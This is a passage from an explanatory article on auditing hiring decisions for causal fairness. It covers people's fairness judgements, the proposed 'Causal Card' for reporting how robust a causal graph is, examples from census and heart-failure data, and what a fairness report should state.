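- whether using it could lead to disparities between groups
- whether it is itself a result of belonging to a sensitive group

People disagreed considerably about what was fair. But the researchers could predict a person's verdict more than 85 per cent of the time from that person's answers on the eight properties. This suggests that people reason in similar ways and often disagree because they see the facts differently. Two people who put the construction firm's unfair effect at 5 and 11 points may disagree only about why women have career gaps. If so, evidence about the gaps could bring their estimates closer together.

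Survey answers still aren't enough to decide the matter. The surveys by Albach and Wright showed that people may call information relevant only because it improves predictions. The questions are also about whole pieces of information rather than causal paths, so someone may think it fair to consider work history and still object to counting a gap in it that another firm's discrimination caused.

Zanna and colleagues would have analysts record their own assumptions, since analysts know these best. Lawyers, auditors, people who know the field and people whom the system affects would join them in deciding which paths are permissible and how much uncertainty is acceptable. At the construction firm, a site supervisor could say how much a builder has to lift, and women who have left the trade could say whether any child care opens before a shift starts. Someone outside the firm should make the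 final decision.

The group should also sort the paths before it sees the estimates. Otherwise it will be tempted to find a reason to excuse whichever path has the largest effect. The group may still change the sorting later, for example if it would require a lottery, but it should record the change and the reason.

### Causal Cards

Anyone who sorts the paths needs to know how far to trust the graph. In October 2026, Zanna and colleagues proposed the *Causal Card*, a document that accompanies an estimate when analysts pass it on to auditors or managers. It has six parts:

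1. the decision and the exact claim about fairness
2. the causal graph or graphs, and where they came from
3. the assumptions and omissions that could change the result
4. whether the result survives under other plausible assumptions
5. a label for the claim, which can be *stable*, *assumption-sensitive* or *unresolved*
6. what the institution decided to do

The label applies to a particular claim, not to the whole graph, because the same graph may support a claim about one effect well and a claim about another poorly.

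Zanna and colleagues filled in a card for the Adult dataset of US census records, using three programs that infer causal arrows from patterns in data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a direct path from sex to income, but no path from race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, left most of the arrows without a definite direction. In its graph, of race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a path to income with a clear direction at every step. No path from any of these four attributes had a definite direction in all three graphs, so the card lists the result as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

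An analyst who had used only GES could truthfully report that it found no path from race to income. This might reach a manager as "race doesn't affect income", a much stronger claim that is very probably false. The dataset has no information on inherited wealth or employers' discrimination, so a program can't find paths through either. A card is meant to keep the original wording and its conditions together.

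The example doesn't show that all three graphs are equally believable, as Zanna and colleagues acknowledge. An economist might reject one of them at a glance. But an expert's graph can also disagree with a program's. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, estimated the effect of sex on whether 299 patients with heart failure died. The direct effect was −6.9 per cent with a graph they had drawn up with a medical expert and +3.2 per cent with one produced by FCI. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't show which sex was worse off, if either was. Someone who reported the result from only one graph, without the margin of error, could have named one sex as disadvantaged when the other graph would have led them to name the opposite one.

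Nobody has yet tested whether auditors or managers understand the cards, or whether the warnings on them change any decisions. The cards would also be clearer if they had separate fields for doubts about the graph and disagreements about fairness, which they now combine. The construction firm's 5-point penalty raises neither problem, because the hiring rule is known and nobody defends the penalty. The size of the effect through work history is equally certain, but whether that effect is unfair depends on the sorting.

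### What a report should state

The full report on a firm may be long, but its first page should state:

1. **The comparison.** Say whose treatment changes and what stays the same.
2. **The graph.** Include who drew it, what it leaves out, and any plausible alternative that would change the result.
3. **Each effect separately, with its margin of error.** The firm's 12, 6 and 5 points are more useful than the total of 23, and they also reveal any cancellation.
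4. **The sorting.** Give a reason for each path, and say who decided and whether they had already seen the estimates.
5. **The verdict under rival sortings.** Readers who disagree about career gaps or the strength test can then find their own figure, from 5 points to 23.
6. **The threshold.** Explain why an effect of this size matters, and how many people it affects. Here the penalty costs 50 jobs for every 1,000 women who apply.
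7. **The conclusion and what should follow.** Say whether the claim is that the practice is unfair, that it is unlawful, or that the evidence leaves the question open. The construction firm should drop the penalty now and try smaller handles before the next round of hiring, while the argument about career gaps continues.
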